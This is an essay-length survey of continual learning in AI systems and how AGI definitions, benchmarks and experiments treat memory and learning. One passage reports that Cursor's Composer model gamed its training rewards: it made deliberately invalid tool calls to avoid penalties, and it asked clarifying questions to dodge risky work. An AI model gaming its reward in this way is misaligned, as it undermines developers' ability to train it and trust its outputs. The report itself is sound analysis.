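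Universal intelligence requires longer memory, because a reward in round one million can depend on something the agent saw in round one. The agent's rule can stay fixed, as AIXI's does, if the whole history remains available to it. A language model may lose access to parts of the history once it outgrows the context window. Forgetting also harms performance under Wang's conditions, because a system that can meet new tasks at any time has little but its experience to rely on. Neither definition specifies how a system should store what it has learned, and a system can learn every new game quickly while retaining nothing from the last one.

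## Learning as one ability among several

A definition of AGI can list quick learning and lasting memory as separate abilities, alongside others such as reasoning and vision, and require all of them. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, takes this approach. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and its level in each.

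### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and his co-authors derived their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which nearly all major IQ tests now draw on. For over a century, psychologists have given people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. They found that dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits, belong to a smaller number of broad ones, such as working memory. The list has ten broad abilities, and each counts for 10 of the 100 points.

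| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only these two models. A current model would probably score higher on some entries. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. The framework treats adaptation as part of on-the-spot reasoning and relates it to ARC-AGI-3, on which Claude Opus 5 has since scored about 30%.

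The framework describes tasks that anyone can give to a model and mark by hand. It therefore depends less on any one set of questions, but two assessors could reach different totals. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" implies, because a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list. For example, a historian who has forgotten multivariate calculus would not get full marks in mathematics.

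### Where learning comes in

Learning appears in two places on the list. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback, then find the new rule when it changes without warning. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and it counts for 1%. Long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it, counts for 10%.

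To test storage, an assessor tells the system something, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then tests it in a new session with external tools switched off. Four points are for linking things, such as a voice with a name, or a named cipher with the steps for using it. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations. The last three are for exact recall, such as repeating a phone number or at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words. In one test, the user asks the system always to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the assessor checks whether it does so without a reminder. The law firm's model would fail the same test if the user told it the firm's reading of indemnities instead.

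None of these tests measures whether a system gets better at something through months of practice. *Continual Learning*, a researcher's commentary on the framework, points out that a system could master storing and retrieving facts without learning from them, in the sense of generalising across tasks and adapting to a changing world. A system could therefore score 100% without improving at its job the way a junior lawyer does.

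Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, thinks that storage is the only item on the list that still needs a breakthrough. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he compares the likely size of that breakthrough to that of the first reasoning models in 2024, and expects ordinary research and engineering to close the other gaps. He gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for storage, because perfect scores on everything else add up to only 90%. *Continual Learning* rejects forecasts of this kind because two scores of zero give no trend to extend. These scores do show no trend, but a test with a pass mark can also hide progress below that mark.

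### Long contexts and retrieval

Developers compensate for the missing memory in ways that *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions". One is to put everything the system might need, such as a company's entire code, into a very long context window. The paper objects that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. Another is retrieval, in which the harness searches a database and copies the relevant passages into the context window. The paper argues that retrieval hides the fact that the model recalls its training unreliably and has no memory of its own experience. It suggests that a real memory might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

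A long context window is not evidence of long-term memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, notes that a system with a huge context window can retain nothing between sessions, and that one with a short window can get through a long task by summarising as it goes.

Systems score well above zero when testers allow external memory. LongMemEval tests whether a system can recall facts planted in a series of earlier conversations. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published results for memory systems on this test range from 68% to 85%. But every answer was stated outright in an earlier conversation, so the test doesn't measure whether the system has worked out how a person reasons, which a colleague would pick up after a few weeks.

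Recalling a fact is also less useful if the fact is out of date. When *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) took points off for relying on obsolete information, the scores of all the models and memory agents fell substantially, and the agents' ranking changed.

Notes can even make a model perform worse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gave ten models a memory scaffold, a kind of scratchpad, for long tasks. Six did worse with it and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5 had the biggest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71. The study suggests that the affected models could use the scratchpad but couldn't handle the extra work of maintaining it. It tested memory only within a task, so it doesn't show that notes fail between sessions, and the ten models did not include the strongest of 2026.

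External memory already provides a good deal of recall, but systems are worse at keeping that memory current and using it. These results therefore support a narrower criticism than the charge that external memory gives a false impression of memory. The storage tests mostly measure recall. A plain text file could hold the phone number, the word list and the rule about commas, so the score of zero depends heavily on the ban on external tools. Whether such a file should count as learning is a separate question, and the framework's rules in effect assume that it shouldn't.

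### How much one zero should cost

A system that is perfect in nine abilities and has no long-term storage scores 90% on this scale. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the total is calculated. An average allows strengths to make up for weaknesses in full, since ten points gained in mathematics cancel ten lost in memory. Fourati uses a family of means in which a number p controls how far this can happen:

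AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula itself has no value, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. The lower p gets, the more the weakest score dominates. Fourati's overall measure is the average value of AGI_p as p runs from −1 to 1:

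AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

For the system without storage, the ordinary average is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%. The geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. Using a millionth of a full score reproduces the published results and gives this system a geometric mean of about 25%. The table adds this system to Fourati's figures for the two models. Those figures use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

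| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 81% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| p = −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall measure | 7% | 24% | 38% |

The choice of tiny number to replace the zero greatly affects the geometric mean but has little effect on the overall measure. If the zero were kept, the overall measure would be about 36% for the system without storage. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

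As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on that test. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

The measure also treats all ten abilities as equally indispensable, which is clearly wrong for people. A deaf historian might score zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. Her overall score would be 38%, the same as for the system without storage. But she is undoubtedly generally intelligent, and she can keep learning all her life. Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses makes sense only for abilities that other abilities depend on, so a definition needs to specify which those are.

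### A checklist or a cluster

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Similarly, he argues, general intelligence is a group of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress can direct her attention more carefully or fall back on what she already knows. Storage is "upstream" of other abilities because a system that can't retain anything can't build up expertise, whereas a slow system can still learn and reason, given time.

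A flat list of ten scores leaves these connections out, and I think Reynolds is right that this matters, but his suggested weights don't fix the problem. He bases them mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In his illustration, reasoning gets 14%, storage 7% and speed 6%. The system with perfect scores in everything but storage would then score 93%, up from 90% under equal weights, and GPT-5 would go from 57% to about 64%.

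The human data are limited because correlations between test scores depend on how people differ, and nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can form new memories. The data can show that slightly better memory goes with slightly better reasoning, but they provide little evidence about a mind that cannot store new memories at all. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and would replace them with results from experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

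His second objection is that developers test a system only once. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow. But a model with fixed weights should do about equally well both times, apart from chance, if the testers use the same settings and start with an empty context window. Its trained abilities are more stable than any person's, but it loses what it learned during a session when the next one starts afresh. The most relevant of the three measures of stability that Reynolds proposes is therefore the "durable learning index", which measures whether a system retains what it is taught across sessions and delays without external support. The other two measure whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds up when conditions change, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

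### Google DeepMind's list

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, gives learning new skills as an example of a metacognitive ability that a general system should have, but doesn't break learning down or supply a test for it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists learning as one of ten faculties, separate from memory and from metacognition, which here means knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Three of its co-authors, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the earlier paper.

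They distinguish six kinds of learning:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill through practice
- learning languages, including programming languages

Practice is the most important addition, because the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI* leave it out. Burnell and colleagues also think AI systems should be able to learn and retain new skills over time, though they say so only in a footnote.

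The framework counts failing to take something in as a failure of learning, and losing it afterwards as a failure of memory. At the law firm, the model understood the partner's correction on Monday and applied it, so its mistake on Tuesday would be a failure of memory. A system could score well on learning without retaining anything. Its poor memory score would still be visible, because the framework doesn't combine the scores into a total where one could offset the other.

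Burnell and colleagues propose measuring each faculty with many different tasks that developers have not seen. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. *Levels of AGI* instead compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. The proposal is still only a plan, and the published profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in existing tests in some areas, including learning.

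According to the paper, a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This understates the achievement, because if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The faculties are related, so the true share would be higher, but still far below half.

The two frameworks also test different things. Hendrycks and his co-authors switch off external tools to isolate the model's own memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. A product that keeps notes in a built-in file could therefore score zero for storage under the first framework and well for memory under the second. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. Giving the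 human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, since people can also keep a phone number in a notebook.

### Human tests for machines

A test can measure different abilities in people and machines. Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning, require the test-taker to complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, which means the picture version was partly a test of the models' vision. Delays in memory tests cause a similar problem. People forget even during an idle weekend, but a stored file doesn't change, so storage tests for machines have to fill the delay with new experiences that could crowd out or confuse the old ones.

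Machines also combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* cites an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and with another person, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Yet leading models of that period could miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". *A Definition of AGI* says that reasoning tests predict people's results on other tests but may not predict a machine's, which is one reason it weights abilities equally. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities won't matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. They also doubt that "short-term" and "long-term" memory, which describe mechanisms in the brain, are useful categories for AI.

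Human tests are still useful, because a claim that a machine is at human level requires comparing it with people. It is fair to test both on a task such as remembering a colleague's instructions for a week. But one ability can't be inferred from another in a machine as it can in a person. A person who knows a lot of history must at some point have been able to store it, so a knowledge test is also indirect evidence about her memory. Extensive knowledge with no ability to store more would suggest a brain injury in a person, but GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storage.

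## What counts as continual learning

Researchers who study continual learning disagree about whether saving notes to a file counts as learning. They use the term "continual learning" for holding information in the context window, writing to external memory, changing the weights during use, and sometimes the periodic retraining that produces a developer's next model.

Suppose an assistant drafts invoices for a building-supplies firm from April to June. In April the bookkeeper corrects it because the firm puts delivery charges on a separate line. In May she tells it that invoices above £5,000 need a manager's approval. In June the firm raises that limit to £10,000. Throughout, she rewords its reminders to late payers, some of whom take offence easily.

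### One set of corrections, four arrangements

If the firm keeps everything in one long session, the context window contains the bookkeeper's exact words, and the assistant can apply a rule seconds after she states it. But if the firm sends 40 invoices a day of 500 tokens each, the record grows by 20,000 tokens a day and fills a million-token window in 50 working days. Some time in June the harness has to delete or summarise the oldest material, including the rule about delivery charges. In their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can silently undo a hard-won improvement if it omits the reasons for it.

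A system with external memory saves the rule about delivery charges in a file that remains after the session ends, and the bookkeeper can read and correct it. In June the system has to replace the £5,000 limit with the new one, because if the file contained both, the assistant might apply the wrong one.

To change the weights during use, the software would train the assistant on each correction as it arrives, or perhaps every night. The assistant could then get delivery charges right with an empty context window and no notes. It might also pick up the bookkeeper's tone from her rewordings without anyone stating a rule. However, nobody could tell what it had learned by reading the weights, and an update about invoices could make its letters worse. The developer would also need a separate copy of the weights, or at least of those that change, for every customer.

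Under periodic retraining, the developer collects conversations from many customers and releases a new version in July. That version may draft better invoices in general, but it should not apply this firm's £10,000 limit to everyone. The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* distinguishes a model's general understanding of the world from its record of the current situation. Retraining on users' conversations improves only the general understanding. A firm could pay for retraining on its own records, but until the new version arrived, the assistant would still repeat every mistake that its notes didn't prevent.

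| Arrangement | What changes | When a correction takes effect | What a new session in July starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text in the window | At once | Nothing |
| External memory | Files or a database | Once the system writes the note and retrieves it | The notes |
| Weights changed during use | This firm's model | After the next update | The changed model |
| Periodic retraining | Everyone's model | At the next release | A model that is better on average |

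*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, treats context, storage and weights as three levels of continual learning. It excludes new releases because they don't adapt continuously and autonomously to experience. Hou and colleagues are stricter about context, since they count learning during use only if it leaves something behind that affects later behaviour. The June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses the term only when deployment changes the weights.

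If continual learning means gaining and keeping new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones, any mechanism that achieves this counts. Learning only within the context window does not qualify, because what the system learned is lost when the session ends. A system that keeps notes qualifies if the notes let it retain and use what it learns. Periodic retraining qualifies only if the developer's staff, who carry it out, count as part of the learner.

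### How new training damages old skills

Most older research was about weights, because training a network on something new can destroy what it could do before. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now usually called catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

The model decides whether to add sales tax to an invoice. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for every invoice and x₂ is 1 only for exports. An output of 1 means "add tax" and 0 means "don't".

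1. Both weights start at 0. Training on domestic invoices, which need tax, raises w₁ to 1. It leaves w₂ alone, because x₂ is 0 for all of them.
2. Training then switches to exports, which need no tax. The output is 1 + 0 = 1, which is wrong.
3. Both weights contribute to this output, so training lowers them by equal amounts until they cancel out, at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5.
4. The model now gets exports right. For domestic invoices its output has fallen from 1 to 0.5, halfway between adding tax and not adding it.

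Weights of 1 and −1 would have handled both kinds of invoice. Training didn't find these weights because the second batch contained no domestic invoices, so the loss didn't include the errors on domestic invoices. A language model has billions of weights, but its tasks share them in the same way.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three broad remedies, and each works in this example. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so training arrives at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that old skills depend on. If it holds w₁ at 1, training has to lower w₂ to −1. A dynamic architecture adds new weights for the new task. Hou and colleagues list another family of methods, which allow only the weight changes that interfere least with earlier tasks. All of these methods have drawbacks. Replay requires old data, regularisation leaves less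 room to change the weights with each new task, and added weights make the model bigger.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for all the data, small changes to its incoming weights no longer affect the result, so training stops adjusting them. The unit may then output zero permanently, and the same can happen to more units over a long series of tasks. Weights can also grow so large that a training step of the usual size hardly changes what the network does. Loss of plasticity would make the office assistant slow to learn July's work, rather than bad at April's, as catastrophic forgetting would.

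### Whether researchers worked on the wrong problems

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argued that the field had concentrated for decades on problems that large models have substantially reduced. Continual-learning research mostly used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, and trained them on many tasks in a row. Wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change their weights in unrelated directions. In the tax example, training on exports wouldn't damage the model's handling of domestic invoices if the two depended on different weights. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size.

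Lampinen's best evidence is how developers already train language models. They start with Internet text, then use selected material, then examples of good answers, then reward. This would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. He also cites research in which a network that had apparently forgotten a task still contained much of what it needed, so retraining only its last layers restored the skill. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, substantially reduce loss of plasticity.

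Sources disagree on whether catastrophic forgetting has become a smaller problem. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy models of 35 years ago. Sequoia Capital reports that Richard Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he helped develop, though he has also founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Hou and colleagues review mixed evidence. In one study of models with one to seven billion parameters, forgetting got worse with size. Another study found that part of the measured loss was "spurious", because the model still had the knowledge but no longer responded to the task correctly.

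Lampinen is probably right about training by large developers, but those developers prevent some of the forgetting by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, lost some abilities during that training until its developers mixed the original kind of training back in, a form of replay. Developers also test each new version before releasing it. An assistant that updated itself every night on one firm's invoices would need similar protection, and somebody would have to automate it.

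Lampinen thinks the real problem is cumulative learning, in which each task helps with others. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster (forward transfer), and the new concept may improve her understanding of the old ones (backward transfer). Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they can't always learn a new domain as efficiently as one would expect from that training. They often learn well within a context window, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned there into later work.

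He sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods, so that the system writes notes, retrieves them when relevant, and later trains its weights on them. Or they might have to remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.

### An experiment with eight methods

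*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compares methods that change the weights with methods that don't. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, and it separates change into two axes, space and time. A change in space means the model has to work in a new domain, as when the invoicing assistant takes on payroll. With a change in time, the task stays the same but the facts change, as when the approval limit goes up.

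The researchers applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

| Family | Method | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA | Rewrites the instructions repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best |
| Prompting | ACE | Adds, keeps and drops entries in a written playbook |
| Supervised training | SFT | All weights, towards correct answers |
| Supervised training | SDFT | All weights, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
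| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | All weights, towards answers that earn more reward than others in the same group |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | All weights, towards the better of the model's own answers |
| Compression | Cartridges | A small stored component that the software loads before each question |
| Compression | In-place TTT | Some weights while the model reads an input, with a reset afterwards |

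SDFT is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a version of itself. Imitating this teacher keeps the model's answers closer to those it would have given before, so the model should change less than under plain SFT.

After every stage the researchers tested the model on every task. If R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after stage i, and there are K stages, they measure transfer as follows:

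Backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}), summed from k = 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k}), summed from k = 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the model's final accuracy on each earlier task with its accuracy just after training on that task. Forward transfer compares the model's accuracy on each task just before training on it with the untrained model's accuracy on the same task. The following scores are invented.

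| | Tools | Finance | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| After tools | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| After finance | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| After biology | 50% | 40% | 75% |

Backward transfer is [(50 − 60) + (40 − 70)] / 2 = −20 points, and forward transfer is [(35 − 30) + (55 − 50)] / 2 = 5 points. A model that never changes scores zero on both, so zero backward transfer is impressive only if the model has also learned something.

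### New domains

For the axis of space, the model trained in turn on using software tools, calculations from financial reports, and biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance during the finance stage but had lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern a little less severely. The compression methods stayed flat or got worse. SDFT and SDPO both ended above their starting points in finance and biology, but only SDFT ended at or above its starting point on all three tasks.

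GEPA's loss is easier to repair than it looks. The experiment carried a single prompt from one stage to the next, but a harness could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. The harness would have to recognise the type of question, which is easy when the choice is between finance and biology but harder when it is between two clients with slightly different rules. Some of the loss may also be due to formatting, since each task required its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

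The test sets were small, with 50 questions on tools, 128 on finance and 68 on biology. At about 55% accuracy, a 50-question test has a standard error of seven percentage points, so SDFT's result on tools can't rule out a modest loss.

### Facts that change

For the time axis, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed between consecutive copies, then tested it on changed facts and on a separate set of stable ones, such as where the writer Jibra'il Dallal died. They call failure to revise an outdated belief "catastrophic memorizing".

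SDFT, the best method across domains, did badly here. Its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA got the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 after one month's changes and 0.24 by the end, because it wrote new facts directly into its prompt. Its optimiser was rewarded for getting changed facts right and was never given stable ones, and its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without scoring lower on stable ones.

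The appendix undermines the most dramatic of these results. Many edits to Wikipedia only reformat a page or reorder a list, so there was no new fact to learn. When the researchers removed such edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged stable facts. SFT and SDFT failed to learn the changed facts. SDPO reached 0.22 on the last month's changes and GRPO reached about the same, against 0.17 for the untrained model. Most methods hardly updated the model's beliefs, and this failure to learn is better evidence for "catastrophic memorizing" than the earlier damage to stable facts.

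A method that keeps a model close to its old version tends to preserve outdated information along with skills. Hou and colleagues cite research in which forgetting depended on how far training moved a model's answers on the new task from its earlier ones. Reinforcement learning tended to produce the solution that moved them least. Staying close to its old behaviour helps the invoicing assistant with delivery charges but becomes a problem when the approval limit goes up.

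The researchers also tested slow change by training the model on company reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. On later years, SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%, while GRPO and the prompting methods got worse. Each year had only 50 test reports. If the 62% comes from a single year, random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, which is not very rare when eight methods are compared.

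The last test used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The eight-billion-parameter model at first failed every chain longer than one step. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains, but this improvement did not come from its own experience.

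### What an eight-billion-parameter model can show

The experiment can show that retaining skills and revising facts are separate abilities, because SDFT retained skills across domains but did not learn the changed facts. It can also show that a method works at least once under stated conditions. It can't show how much a frontier model would forget, since size affects forgetting and the researchers tested only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A larger model would probably also make better use of a long playbook, so the failures of GEPA and ACE here are weak evidence against using notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns against reading its results as a final ranking of methods.

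Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested frontier models instead, with tasks that experts had checked. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement (2026)*, the models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each system went through every series of tasks twice, once with what it had kept from earlier tasks and once without:

gain = score with carried-over experience − score without it

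A strong model that scores 80% both times has a gain of zero, while a weaker one that goes from 45% to 60% has a gain of 15 points. Measuring the gain separates learning from prior ability, which an ordinary test score can't do. Keeping earlier material in the context window worked better than systems built to manage memory. Agents often relied too much on what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier.

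### Where current methods fit

Hou and colleagues classify methods by when learning happens, where its results are stored and how the update works. In classical continual learning, learning happens after pre-training but before release, the results are stored in the weights, and the update uses gradients computed from supplied data. Newer methods vary more in these respects.

| Method | When | Where | How |
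|---|---|---|---|
| Classical continual learning | Before release | Weights | Gradients on supplied data |
| TTRL | During use | Weights | Rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts |
| MemoryBank | During use | Notes | Strengthens important memories and lets others fade |
| Voyager | During use | Skill library | Writes programs for tasks and stores them for reuse |

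Some methods store what they learn in more than one place. AgentEvolver changes its weights and also keeps a memory of selected attempts, and SKILL0 builds a skill library before training the model to work without it. According to the survey, notes and context are easy to write and read, while weights are harder to update but give the most stable recall.

The four kinds of forgetting in the survey match the four ways the invoicing assistant might go wrong. New training can overwrite its weights. Its notes can fill up with old rules until it retrieves the wrong one. An instruction can drop out of a full context window or get lost in the middle. A saved procedure can stop working when the firm changes its accounting software. Each failure needs a different repair, and the firm can't tell from a wrong invoice which one occurred.

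Hou and colleagues also require that a system update itself from its own experience to count as learning. Companies tend to blur this distinction. Programmers often give a coding assistant a file of rules and revise it as the project changes. The assistant's work improves, but a person has noticed the problem and chosen the remedy. By that standard, the invoicing assistant hasn't learned anything if the bookkeeper maintains its file, though it may have if it writes the file itself in response to her corrections. This distinction seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether the system uses notes or weights.

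### What developers had deployed by late 2026

Many AI products carry information forward in stored notes. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes memory features in ChatGPT and Claude that summarise conversations into a profile of the user, which the software inserts at the start of the next conversation. Coding agents load instruction files at the start of each session, and some summarise hours of work when the context window fills up. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues also report that memory is widely used, while changing the weights after release is still being researched.

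The clearest commercial case of a model whose weights change frequently is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Cursor had already improved Tab, a smaller model that handles over 400 million requests a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. In March 2026 it described a similar procedure for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

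In a comparison test on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid writing risky code. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

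Composer's training is periodic retraining at very short intervals. A programmer's correction in the morning can affect the model by the afternoon, but only as a tiny part of the training signal from all users, and everyone gets the same weights. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would come closer to what the building-supplies firm needs.

Some research systems update their weights during use. Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a framework from Princeton that runs on the user's own computers and trains a model on live conversations while the model continues to work. Google's Titans and Hope contain parts that change their weights as they read, but in the published experiments the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. A separate set of weights for every user would be expensive to run,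 because providers save money by serving many people at once from a shared set. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says companies trust static weights because they expect a model that worked yesterday to work today.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Mint's October column still described released models as frozen. A system built on notes might still fulfil the prediction, depending on what the notes enable it to do.

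### What a test has to show

To credit the invoicing assistant with continual learning, a tester would start a new session in July and compare the assistant with a copy that had the same software but none of the three months' experience. Without that copy, the tester might mistake what the model already knew in April for something it had learned since.

Retention requires the assistant to follow April's rule on delivery charges after three months of other work. It must also do everything else as well and as safely as before. Hou and colleagues review a study in which training on a sequence of tasks made models less safe and less capable in general. The assistant has to apply the rule to a real order in which nobody mentions delivery charges, not just repeat it when asked. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test that also checks whether systems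 bring up relevant facts when a question only implies them, and whether they combine new facts with old knowledge.

To measure transfer, the tester could give both copies an unfamiliar but related job, such as issuing credit notes to customers who return goods. The experienced copy should need fewer corrections than the other, because it has learned how the firm treats delivery charges, approvals and difficult customers. The job has to overlap with the earlier work, or even a good learner would gain little from its experience.

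A speaker at the AI Engineer conference (2026) argued that a system must both remember information and revise its beliefs when it gets new evidence. For example, an assistant should stop asking for approval of a £7,000 invoice once the approval limit rises to £10,000. It should still remember the old limit, because if an auditor asks in July why a manager approved a £7,000 invoice in May, the right answer depends on the rule that applied then. Rules that didn't change, such as the one on delivery charges, should stay as they were.

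Improvement without human curation is the hardest requirement to define, because people learn from teachers too. The bookkeeper's ordinary corrections count as experience, since a new employee would get the same ones. Curation begins when someone edits the notes, picks the training examples or repairs the reward after the system learns to exploit it, as Cursor's engineers did. A tester can exclude curation by freezing the software in April and allowing only normal office work until July.

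We could still infer little about the same product at another firm from a single pass in July. Two identical copies will diverge as they learn from different people, and one might pick up bad habits that the other doesn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want testers to give many copies different experiences and track how each develops. They accept that nobody can test a system fully after every update.

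## Whether continual learning is necessary for general intelligence

People who say that AGI needs continual learning may mean any of three things. They may mean that a system that can't keep learning is by definition not generally intelligent, whatever else it can do. They may mean that such a system can't do most jobs, because people learn so much of a job by doing it. Or they may mean that nobody can build AGI until researchers invent a new method of continual learning.

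Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. A person who defines AGI by economic value has no reason to accept the claim about meaning, but may still think that no frozen model will ever do most jobs. Someone else may think that AGI must by definition keep learning, but that larger versions of today's models will do so without any new method.

Richard Sutton's demand for agents that keep learning from their own experience is a claim about what "general intelligence" means. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025, first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence") makes the stronger claim that nothing counts as generally intelligent unless it can learn new things quickly from little data. A system that kept learning all its life, but slowly, would therefore not qualify.

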